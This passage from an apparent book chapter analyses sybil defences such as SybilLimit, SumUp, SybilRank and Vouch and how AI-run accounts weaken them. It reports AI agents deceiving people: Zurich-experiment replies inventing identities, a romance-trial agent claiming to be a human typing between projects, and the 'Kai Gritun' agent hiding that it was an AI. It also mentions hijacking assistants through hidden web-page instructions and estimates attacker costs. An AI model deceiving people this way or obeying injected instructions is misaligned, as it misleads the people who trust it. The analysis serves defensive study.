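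The calculation covers only Nadia's routes that stay among honest members. A few of her thousands of routes will cross an attack edge, and the attacker can make those end wherever it likes. She therefore counts how many newcomers she has accepted through each tail, and rejects anyone who would push a tail's count far above the average. With this rule, the stray routes add at most another O(log n) sybils per attack edge.

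The theorem assumes that the honest part of the network is fast mixing and that the number of attack edges is small compared with n / log n. Under these conditions, with high probability, nearly every honest member accepts nearly all the other honest members and at most O(log n) sybils per attack edge. The few remaining honest members, usually close to the attack edges, have no proven protection. In simulations on the synthetic million-member network, SybilLimit accepted about 10 sybils per attack edge, so accepted sybils would equal honest members in number at around 100,000 attack edges.

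No method that relies only on mixing time can limit sybils much more tightly than SybilLimit does. Yu and colleagues prove that an attacker can always attach a small cluster of sybils to each attack edge without making the network mix noticeably more slowly. Any such method must therefore accept at least a constant number of sybils per attack edge.

SybilLimit does not pass trust along a chain. If Nadia accepts Hall Finder, she learns nothing about its honesty or its authority to ask for a deposit. She can't even tell whether it is a distinct person, since it could be one of the ten. She learns from the theorem only that sybils make up a small share of all the accounts she accepts.

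### SumUp and bogus votes

Ten sybils per attack edge can still swing a vote. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), by Tran, Min and colleagues, presents SumUp, which aims to limit bogus votes on each item to about one per attack edge. SumUp limits what fake accounts can do without deciding which accounts are fake. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this approach sybil tolerance, as opposed to sybil detection, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*.

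A trusted vote collector gathers votes along paths through the trust graph, using an approximation of maximum flow. If every link could carry only one vote, an attacker with 100 attack edges could cast at most 100 votes, but a collector with 20 friends could receive only 20 votes in total. SumUp solves this by giving links near the collector more capacity. The collector sends out roughly as many tickets as it expects honest votes, and they spread from friend to friend. Each link can carry one vote plus one for every ticket that passed along it. The tickets run out farther from the collector, so an attack edge there can carry only one vote.

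This works when the voters are a small part of the membership, because the tickets then stay close to the collector. On Digg, a news site where readers voted on articles, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, or 1% of active users. An attack edge close to the collector can carry many bogus votes, so SumUp cuts the capacity of links that repeatedly carry votes the collector marks as bad. In tests on the friendship networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp limited bogus votes to the number of attack edges and still collected more than 90% of honest votes.

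Suppose Hall Finder's operator has 100 attack edges in a network with a million honest members. The table gives the approximate limits for that case and for larger numbers of attack edges.

| Attack edges | Sybils accepted by SybilGuard | Sybils accepted by SybilLimit | Bogus votes counted by SumUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | more than the honest members | 10,000 | 1,000 |
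| 10,000 | more than the honest members | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With 100 attack edges, SybilLimit limits the sybils to one for every thousand honest members. But in a vote on whether Hall Finder is reliable, the operator's 1,000 accepted sybils can still outvote 500 honest people who say no. SumUp would count about 100 of the sybils' votes and at least 450 of the honest ones, so the operator would need several times as many attack edges to win.

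### Do honest networks mix fast?

Yu and colleagues tested their assumption on friendships from Friendster and LiveJournal and on DBLP, a database of computer science papers, treating co-authors as friends. Routes of 10 to 15 steps were enough for SybilLimit to work well, and it accepted 10 to 20 sybils per attack edge.

In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured the mixing time directly and got much larger numbers. They used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how much the probabilities of a walk's location differed from those of an endless walk. From the worst starting points, reducing this difference to 0.1 took at least 1,500 to 2,500 steps on LiveJournal and about 100 to 400 on DBLP, YouTube and Facebook. Most starting points needed fewer steps, but usually still more than 10 or 15.

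Part of the difference came from how Yu and colleagues had prepared their data. They had removed members with fewer than five links, who tend to be in poorly connected parts of the network. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, it mixed much faster, but it also shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, so a real service that did this would turn away about three-quarters of its users.

Longer routes weaken the limit, because the number of sybils accepted grows with g × w. Lengthening routes from 10 steps to 100 would raise the number accepted per attack edge from about 10 to about 100. Mohaisen and colleagues concede that the formal definition of fast mixing may be stricter than SybilLimit needs, and that a service could work for most people while rejecting those in the slowest-mixing parts of the network. They also found that networks of people who really know each other, such as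 co-authors, tend to mix more slowly than looser online networks. This is awkward for SybilLimit, which assumes fast mixing, because these are also the networks where an attacker would find it hardest to win friendships.

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a similar method, SybilInfer. They concluded that all four essentially rank accounts by how well they connect to a trusted account, and so pick out the close-knit community around it. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities did about as well.

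An honest person in a different community can therefore look like a sybil. The researchers attached sybils to eight real networks and measured how often each method ranked a random sybil below a random honest member. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores fell closer to 0.5 the more sharply a network divided into communities, with a correlation of −0.81. The attacker could do better still by befriending people close to the trusted account. In a Facebook network of graduate students, sybils that did this ranked above honest members.

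These results don't contradict the SybilLimit theorem. In all eight networks, the researchers added fewer than two sybils per attack edge. SybilLimit allows about ten, so it could have accepted them all without exceeding its bound. But a platform would want to catch those sybils too, and the theorem doesn't help against an attacker with that many friends.

### Sybils with real friends

Attackers on Renren, then China's largest social network, were in that position. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 sybils that the company had banned. Only 20% were linked to another sybil. The largest connected group contained 63,541 sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges, or about 155 per sybil. No group had more internal links than attack edges, so no narrow cut separated the sybils from real users.

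The sybils had made these friendships by sending requests. People accepted 26% of them, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. Many sybils used photos of attractive young people and approached popular members, who are less careful about whom they accept. The links between sybils also seem to have been accidental. They appeared at random points in each account's life, and the software that attackers used to find popular members sometimes led one sybil to another.

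Yang and colleagues caught sybils by their behaviour instead. They set simple thresholds for how many friend requests an account sends, how many people accept them and whether its friends know each other. In a test sample, these thresholds identified nearly 99% of the sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real users. Renren used a version of this method to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

According to Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu's *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (2016), a 2013 survey by Alvisi and colleagues found that the narrow cut was the only structural property of networks that helped to detect sybils, but showed in simulations on a real network that it failed against attacks like those on Renren. Alvisi and colleagues also doubted that any method could separate honest communities from fake ones across a whole network. They proposed giving each user a personal list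 of trusted accounts from their own community.

### What platforms do with the graph

Friendship graphs can still help decide which accounts to check first. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, starts by assigning trust to several accounts known to be real. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After enough rounds, each account's trust would be proportional to its number of friends, whether it was a sybil or an honest user. So SybilRank stops after about log n rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts for inspection, lowest scores first. Choosing the starting accounts from several communities reduces the problem that Viswanath, Post and colleagues found.

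Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users and 14 full-time staff who looked for fake accounts. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. SybilRank saved the staff a lot of work, but the test doesn't show how many fakes it missed. A sybil with many real friends would have scored well and stayed off the list. Cao and colleagues say they designed SybilRank for fakes made cheaply and in bulk, which can't befriend many real users.

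Later methods use the fact that some people accept strangers much more readily than others. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which users are likely to befriend fakes and gives those users' links less weight. At Tuenti it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. SybilEdge, which *Friend or Faux* (2020) tested on Facebook, uses people's responses to a new account's friend requests. It scored above 0.9 on the 0-to-1 measure that Viswanath, Post and colleagues used, even for accounts that had sent only a few requests.

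By 2025 the field had largely moved from random walks to machine learning. The most recent methods covered in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, a survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), mostly use graph neural networks, which learn to classify an account from its own features and those of the accounts around it. Many also use profiles, posts and changes over time. These methods have no theorem like SybilLimit's, and the data for testing them is poor. One study, for example, assumed that every account deleted after a certain period was fake and every surviving one was real.

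The survey argues that AI makes the graph more important. A fake account can now produce a convincing photo, biography and posts, but it can't make anyone accept its friend request. This is a milder form of the old assumption that attack edges are scarce. But Renren's users accepted a quarter of fake accounts' friend requests even before chatbots could hold a good conversation.

### Doing without scarce attack edges

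Schoenebeck and colleagues try to drop that assumption. They suppose that a random fraction of honest people will befriend any sybil that asks, and that everyone else will refuse. An attacker can befriend as many of these gullible people as it likes. Their method is also meant to do less than SybilLimit. It produces a list of accounts, drawn from the well-connected core of the network, that should contain no sybils, and it leaves all other accounts unclassified.

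SybilLimit relies on people being more likely to be friends if they live near each other or have similar incomes or beliefs. It treats these similarities as distances on a map and checks whether an account has enough friends in one neighbourhood. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 people, any two of whom are friends with probability 0.2, and 10% of them are gullible enough to befriend a sybil (a fake account). An honest resident has about 20 friends there. A sybil can have only about 10, because the other 90 residents refuse it, and its friends elsewhere don't count, even if it has thousands.

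The gullible fraction must therefore be smaller than the chance that two neighbours are friends. The main theorem also requires a limit on the total number of sybils, because an attacker without one could copy the whole network, as in Cheng and Friedman's proof. Starting from one account known to be honest removes that requirement, but the gullible fraction must then be smaller than the cube of the friendship probability, which is 0.2³, or 0.8%, in the example.

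Schoenebeck and colleagues checked whether four real networks had the necessary structure. On a Facebook data set of 4,039 people, the core contained about 19% of users when its members had to be friends with 20% of those near them, and 34% when the requirement was 10%. On Epinions, the core contained only 2% of users even when the requirement was 5%. A list like this could supply reliable votes for a recommendation system, but it would leave out most honest people. The tests also did not measure how many people are gullible, and the guarantee depends on that number.

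### Cheaper friends and borrowed accounts

AI can weaken these limits by making friendships cheaper. Liu, Gao and colleagues, in *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (2015), model the number of attack edges as the attacker's budget divided by the cost of keeping up one relationship:

g = R / E

Here R is the budget for a given period and E is the cost of maintaining one friendship for that period, including any paid workers or chatbots who keep the conversation going. Suppose Hall Finder's operator has £1,000 a month. If each friendship costs £10 in a worker's time, the operator can maintain 100 attack edges, and SybilLimit lets in about 1,000 sybils. If an AI agent can maintain a friendship for 10p, the same budget pays for 10,000 attack edges and lets in about 100,000 sybils. At 1p, the operator can maintain 100,000 attack edges, at which point there are as many sybils as honest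 members and the guarantee is worthless.

The formula leaves out people who would never befriend a stranger, whom Liu and colleagues treat separately. Schoenebeck and colleagues' method also depends on how many such people there are. If the gullible fraction in the example rose from 10% to 25%, a sybil could have more friends in the neighbourhood than an honest resident. Their theorem also assumes that gullible people are scattered at random. If everyone in an office used the same assistant, and it accepted every friend request, an attacker could take over that whole neighbourhood at once.

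Liu and colleagues point out that the SybilLimit theorem describes a network at a single moment. Over time, an attacker can delete sybils and register new ones, gradually defeating the rule that limits how many newcomers each tail lets in. Eventually it can get an unlimited number of sybils accepted without adding any attack edges. It can also let some friendships lapse and spend the money on others closer to a trusted account, which is effective against SybilRank. An AI agent that can run thousands of conversations for months makes these slow attacks cheap to carry out.

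AI can also cause a problem by running an account that already has friends. If Ruth hands her whole account to her assistant, her friendships stay the same, so SybilLimit treats her as before, just as EigenTrust did. This is correct by SybilLimit's own standard, because Ruth is still one person with one account, but Nadia's link to her now leads to a program.

If an attacker gains control of the assistant, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, all of Ruth's friendships with honest people become attack edges, because Yu and colleagues count an honest account under an attacker's complete control as a sybil. An attacker who took over 1,000 such assistants, each with 20 honest friends, would have 20,000 attack edges and room for about 200,000 sybils. The theorem would still hold, but the increase in attack edges would not be visible in the graph. Methods that look for suspicious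 friend requests would not help either, because these accounts would not need to send any.

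## Experiments in which people trusted AI-run accounts

Advogato and SybilLimit limit the damage from fake accounts only if honest people rarely befriend or certify them. People online tend to decide whom to trust based on a familiar name, mutual friends, and how someone comes across in conversation. Software can imitate all three cues, and experiments since 2005 have tested each one.

### A friend's name and friends in common

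In a 2005 experiment reported in *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues measured how much a friend's name helps a fraudster. They collected lists of friends from social networking sites, then sent students at Indiana University an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university password. A control group got the same email from an invented person with a university address.

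The friend's name raised the share of students who entered a valid password from 16% to 72%. Hoffman (2007) gives the counts as 15 of 94 and 349 of 487. The site then displayed a message that its server was busy, and some students returned and re-entered their passwords many times, although the address bar showed that the site did not belong to the university. Jagatic and colleagues concluded that a familiar sender leads people to overlook important clues. The students may have been right to trust their friends, but they were wrong about the second of the six questions, whether the sender was who it claimed to be.

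The researchers also tried to test whether people trust a message more when a friend forwards it from a group of friends. A coding error spoiled the test by sending students a message that seemed to have started with them but had someone else's name on it. Even so, 139 of 260 students (53%) entered their passwords, which is weak evidence about forwarding but shows how many people will act on a message that makes no sense.

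Mutual friends can make people more willing to accept a stranger's friend request. For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks, using simple software that posted random quotations as status updates. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen strangers, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who accepted. The paper gives an acceptance rate of 54.6% for this second group, but its overall total of 3,055 acceptances implies that 2,079 (59%) accepted, and The Register (2011) also reported 59%. The rate rose to as much as 80% as the number of mutual friends grew.

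The second group were all friends of people who accept strangers, so they may have been less cautious themselves, which could explain some of this increase. But if having friends in common did make the difference, people were treating a friendship as a vouch, even though the mutual friend had only accepted a stranger's request. Each careless acceptance would then have made the next one more likely.

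Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had reported them as spam. The fake accounts made an average of 30 real friends each, and Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that it is unsafe for a sybil defence to assume that fake accounts can't make many real friends.

### Changing minds on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum of nearly 4 million users who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta".

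From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. The third version used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and chose one by knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, so the accounts were not entirely AI-run.

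The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic replies 17% and the third version's replies 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the abstract, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments.

The comparison with humans probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three versions, but they didn't assign any to human writers. The 3% covers all the direct replies that people chose to write, including careless ones, while the AI posted only the best of its 16 attempts. The researchers also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since disappeared from the forum. A delta shows that a reply was persuasive but doesn't guarantee that it was true.

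Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released after the experiment. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, give examples including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jøsang wants recommendations to rest on first-hand experience, but here the AI made up the experience. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI disagreed more than human members did and relied more on outside sources. These differences could have revealed that the commenter was an AI, but apparently nobody noticed them.

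The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The people it tried to persuade had not agreed to take part, and the researchers knew that the forum banned undisclosed AI. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, but the advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but argued that the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish the results.

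Reddit was better than its users at spotting the accounts. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers disclosed them. This fits the moderators' count, since they listed only 13 accounts as still active, out of the 34 that Jaidka and Ahmed count. All 34 were sybils, since one team controlled them, and a platform can look for signs of shared control that someone reading a single comment can't see.

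### A week of messages

In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months building a close relationship with a victim by text, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could build the relationship.

Researchers told volunteers that they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. All the partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the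 volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the AI significantly higher trust scores than the human partner (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. About 46% (roughly ten people) did what the AI asked, and 18% (roughly four) did what the human asked.

The size of this difference is very uncertain because so few people took part. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The staff lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, but the models were early 2025 versions, and later ones are more capable.

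Several volunteers briefly suspected that the agent was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer her and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, people accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today."

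When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained usable clues. Participants made little use of these clues until they were told that one partner was an AI.

### Do people recognise AI when asked?

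People can fail to recognise an AI even when asked directly which of two chat partners is human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which 284 people took part in five-minute Turing tests. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side, then decided which was the person. Bradley (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*, reports that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an earlier online game with two-minute chats in which players recognised bots 60% of the time.

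In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues put 786 people into teams of three that worked together by text chat. Some teams included one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure. They labelled 32% of the AI agents and 28% of the humans as AI, which is no better than chance.

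People tended to suspect that teammates were AIs if they replied quickly, wrote fluently or seemed scripted, but these suspicions had little to do with which teammates were AIs. Software could accurately tell humans from AIs using the same conversations. An agent's manner affected trust more than whether the teammate was human. Participants trusted humans slightly more than AI agents, with average scores of 5.47 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, but agents told to be supportive scored 5.57 and agents told to be contrary scored 4.87.

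Much less is known about longer contact. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, reports finding no published study in which judges talked to such a copy for weeks or months. Over that time, an agent has more chances to contradict itself, but the other person also has more reason to forgive it. Gressel and colleagues describe their seven-day trial as the first to study a relationship with a hidden AI for that long, but real scams often last for months.

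### What a friendship costs an attacker

We can use these results to estimate roughly how AI has changed the effort needed to get a friend request accepted and, separately, the effort needed to keep up a relationship.

Getting a friend request accepted was already cheap in 2011. Boshmaf and colleagues mention black-market prices of up to $29 for a fake account with the software to run it, or about $1 per friend at 30 friends per account. More recently, insiders at scam operations told Gressel and colleagues that an identity for setting up a profile costs $70 to $100, or $2.30 to $3.30 per friend at the same rate, so this part of the cost may have risen. AI could lower it by writing more appealing profiles and messages, but since 19% of strangers already accepted, a higher acceptance rate could cut the cost per friend by a factor of five at most. None of these experiments measured acceptance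 rates for accounts run by language models.

AI could save more on conversation. The romance trial required at least 1.75 hours with each partner over the week. Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour. The week then costs $17.50 if the worker handles one chat at a time, or $1.75 per chat if the worker handles ten at once. Suppose an AI agent sends 40 messages a day and has to read 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before each one. At $3 per million tokens, the week costs

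7 × 40 × 5,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $4.20.

Dividing these costs by the trial's compliance rates (18% for humans and 46% for the AI) gives the cost per person who does what the account asks.

| Who writes the messages | One week of conversation | Each person who complies |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, one chat at a time | $17.50 | $97 |
| Worker, ten chats at once | $1.75 | $10 |
| AI at $3 per million tokens | $4.20 | $9 |
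| AI at $0.30 per million tokens | $0.42 | $1 |

A middle estimate is that AI makes a useful friendship about ten times cheaper, but the true figure could be anywhere from no saving to a hundredfold one. The wage, token prices and message counts are assumptions, and the compliance rates come from only 22 people. The insiders said in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a language model, which supports the low end of the range. The SybilLimit example, in which the cost falls from £10 to 10p, is at the high end.

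### When a real friend sends AI text

An AI-assisted account raises a different problem. Anyone who vouches for Ruth's honesty is right, but she may never have checked the message her AI assistant wrote about the hall.

The phishing study suggests that Nadia will be less careful with this message because it comes from a friend. That makes sense if Ruth has already checked Hall Finder's claim. If she hasn't, Nadia is giving the claim trust that she would never have given Hall Finder itself. Jagatic and colleagues suggested digitally signed email as a defence, since it would have exposed many of their forged messages. A signature wouldn't help Nadia, because this message really came from Ruth's account.

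Telling people that AI is involved might not change how they feel about the sender. Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, asked 307 people to read ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile. A label described the partner as human or AI, although AI had written all the answers. The label made no significant difference to how interested or close people felt. They responded instead to how good and how human the answers seemed.

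This is only indirect evidence about Ruth, because the participants were judging strangers and the label described the partner rather than a writing tool. Feeling close to someone is also different from trusting a factual claim. If Ruth's message carried a note that her assistant had written it, Nadia might like Ruth just as much and still decide to ring the library. She would be right to, because the note is relevant to who wrote the message and whether anyone checked it, and has little to do with Ruth's honesty.

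Without such a note, people have to guess, and they often suspect the wrong person. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes this on AskHistorians, a Reddit forum she helps moderate. Members increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it, but the accused are often real experts, and in one case a famous historian. People still learning English and people with disabilities are often accused, and some of the accused leave the forum. In *Journalists will have to prove they're human*, Kahn (2026) noticed similar accusations elsewhere on Reddit. Lowering a person's trust score whenever readers suspected AI would therefore penalize many honest people.

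AI-assisted messages can be unsafe even when a person runs the account. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Scam workers commonly paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and ask it to draft the reply.

### Moderators and meeting in person

Gilbert cites estimates that AI generates as much as 40% of the content on LinkedIn but only about 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia, and gives volunteer moderators much of the credit for the lower share. The true share on Reddit could be higher, because moderators and detection software both miss some AI text. The r/changemyview moderators, for example, banned undisclosed AI but learned of the Zurich experiment only when the researchers told them.

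AskHistorians also has experts among its moderators who remove any answer that isn't thorough, whoever wrote it. This addresses the fifth question, whether the item is true, more directly than trying to tell whether a person wrote it. But it takes a lot of volunteers' time, and Gilbert admits that she and her fellow moderators sometimes ban real people by mistake.

An AI agent can't meet someone in person by itself. The romance trial allowed only text, which removed some of the best chances to expose the agent. Video calls are a weaker check than they used to be, because scam operations now routinely use face-swapping software, and sometimes a stand-in, for short "verification" calls. An operator could also hire someone to meet Nadia, but thousands of sybils would require thousands of meetings, which would make friendships expensive again. Personhood credentials, which show that an account's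 holder is a distinct real person, are meant to provide a similar check online.

A platform could count only friendships between people who have met. This rule would exclude many honest users and, judging by Mohaisen and colleagues' results, leave a network that mixes slowly. It also wouldn't help with Ruth's message, since she and Nadia have met many times. Nadia would do better to ring Ruth and ask whether she checked the booking herself.

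## Vouch: lists of trusted contributors in open-source software

Open-source software projects get much of their code from people the maintainers have never met. On GitHub, the website that hosts many of these projects, anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer reviews the code, then merges it into the project or closes the request. For years, contributors had to understand a program well enough to change it, and that work deterred most careless ones. AI has made plausible code easy to produce, but maintainers still have to read it.

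Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, ran into this problem with Ghostty, his terminal program. In SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, he recalls getting perhaps one bad pull request every six months before AI. By 2025 it felt like one every other week. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling reports a similar increase across the 300-odd projects he manages. Sourav Rudra writes in It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* that cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for bug reports because AI-generated ones had swamped its maintainers.

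Hashimoto first required Ghostty's contributors to disclose any use of AI, but that only works if they are honest. In February 2026 he released Vouch, which closes a project to strangers until someone trusted lets them in. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, describes Vouch as a response to a "deluge of worthless AI-generated PRs". Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh, credits the idea to a system that another developer was already using in the Pi project.

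### The list and who can change it

Each project keeps a text file called VOUCHED.td with one username per line. As mitchellh explains in *Vouch*, the tool's own guide, a plain name means the project has vouched for that user. A minus sign before the name means the project has denounced them, and a reason can follow. Anyone not listed is treated as unknown.

When someone opens a pull request, an automatic check looks up the author in this file. A project can have the check close requests from unknown and denounced users, or only from denounced ones. A later version of the guide, which ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) reproduces, extends the check to issues, the posts in which people report bugs or suggest changes. The check lets through bots, as well as collaborators who can already change the project's code. The exemption for bots probably covers only accounts that GitHub labels as bots, such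 as those that update a project's software libraries, so an AI agent with an ordinary account would need a vouch like anyone else.

To vouch for someone, a collaborator writes "vouch" in a comment under that person's issue, and the program adds the person's name to the file. At first only people with write access could do this. The later version also lets people with GitHub's triage role vouch, who sort incoming reports but can't change the code. A project can name other vouchers in a second file. Vouched contributors can't vouch for anyone else unless the project lets them. PGP similarly separates accepting a person's key from trusting that person's signatures on other keys.

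Hashimoto wants it to be easy for newcomers to get vouched for. In answers to common questions quoted by It's FOSS, he says that people in his own projects only have to introduce themselves in an issue and describe how they would like to contribute. He is mainly trying to stop people who submit low-effort work without talking to the maintainers. Anyone who abuses the privilege can expect to be denounced.

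This kind of vouch is closer to permission to request a review than to a character reference. A reviewer still has to approve the code.

### When one project reads another's list

Projects can also read one another's lists, which makes trust transitive. Hashimoto suggests that a user who has proved trustworthy in one project can automatically count as trustworthy in another.

Suppose Tomas introduces himself to project A, which makes a calendar app, and a maintainer there vouches for him. Project B reads A's list, and project C, which makes encryption software, reads B's. Tomas then opens a pull request at C, where nobody has heard of him. If A's vouch reaches C through B, this is what C has learned:

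| Question about Tomas | What C has learned |
|---|---|
| Is he a distinct person? | Nothing, since one person could introduce several accounts to A. |
| Is he who he says he is? | Only that he is using the username A vouched for. |
| Is he honest and competent? | A little. Someone at A was willing to look at his work, perhaps because of one polite message. |
| Did he write the code? | Nothing. |
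| Does the code do what he says it does? | Nothing until C reviews it. |
| May he ask for the action? | He may ask for a review, because C chose to accept B's list. He may not merge the code. |

C's maintainers might have looked carefully at B before relying on its list. If B later starts reading A's list, Tomas gets into C without C's maintainers knowing, which is what Christianson and Harbison feared would happen if trust were transitive. Jøsang's rule about purpose also implies that the opinion of A's maintainers should count for less at C, because someone who can spot a promising contributor to a calendar app may know nothing about encryption.

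If A withdraws its vouch, the effect on C depends on how the lists connect. Hashimoto's guide doesn't explain how often a project updates the names it gets from another list, or whether names that B takes from A pass to C. In his launch post, he wrote that he hoped for automatic sharing between projects eventually. Later that month, he updated the check so that it could read a file in a separate repository, which let an organisation keep one list for all its projects.

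There are at least three possibilities. If C's check reads only B's own file, and B consults A's file without copying it, A's vouch never gets Tomas into C. If C's check follows the connection to A's file, C accepts him at first, but he becomes unknown to C as soon as A removes him. If B has copied A's names into its own file, C keeps accepting him until someone at B deletes the copy.

When two projects copy names from each other's lists, a name becomes very hard to remove. Suppose A also imports names from B. If A deletes Tomas, its next update copies him back from B's list. To remove him permanently, the two projects would have to delete him at the same time or keep a record of whom they have removed.

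Removing Tomas also makes him unknown rather than denounced, so he can keep opening pull requests at C if C blocks only denounced users. If A denounces him instead, B may have both a copied vouch for him and a new warning about him, and the guide has no rule for choosing between them.

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, points out that projects can't undo a group of bad vouches efficiently unless they record who made each vouch, when, why and which list it came from. The file has room for such notes but doesn't require them. The project's edit history shows who added each line, but someone has to search through it. Another commenter belongs to a community that records every invitation. When it bans a member, everyone who joined through that member loses access until moderators review them, and everyone further up the chain temporarily loses the right to invite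 people.

Vouch also doesn't limit how many names a list can contain, whereas Advogato limited how many accounts one deceived member could let in. If C reads a list that an attacker controls, the attacker can add any number of sybils through that one link.

### The Kai Gritun account

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database program PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the sender introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent looking for projects to contribute to. As a credential, it cited at least six pull requests that OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, had merged.

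The agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories in two weeks. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that maintainers merged its code into Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two tools for software developers. The agent did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI. It also emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the merged code as proof of its ability.

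Socket, the security company where Lawson works, called this reputation farming, which means producing a lot of activity to look trustworthy. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so its operator may simply have wanted customers. Socket found nothing malicious in the code and acknowledged that it had improved the projects. But Socket was concerned that somebody could build the same kind of reputation to prepare an attack.

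If all 95 projects had used Vouch and required a vouch, the check would have slowed the agent down by closing its requests to each project until someone there vouched for the account. But an AI agent can easily write 95 short introductions, and the Reddit and WhatsApp experiments suggest that many maintainers would have thought a person wrote them. If the projects had shared their lists, one vouch might have been enough for all of them. The maintainers of Nx would have had a better reason than an introduction to vouch for the account, because they had already accepted its work.

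This wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Vouch has no rule against AI, and a project's maintainers might be happy to vouch for an agent that writes useful code. The merged requests were evidence of competence, but they didn't show who was running the account, how many other accounts that operator had, or what the agent would do with more trust. The maintainers also didn't know they were dealing with an AI.

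The account averaged just over one pull request per repository, so most maintainers would have seen nothing unusual, but GitHub could see all 103 requests. Renren caught sybils by applying thresholds to friend requests across its whole network, and a code-hosting site could look for similar patterns without judging anyone's code or prose.

### The xz backdoor

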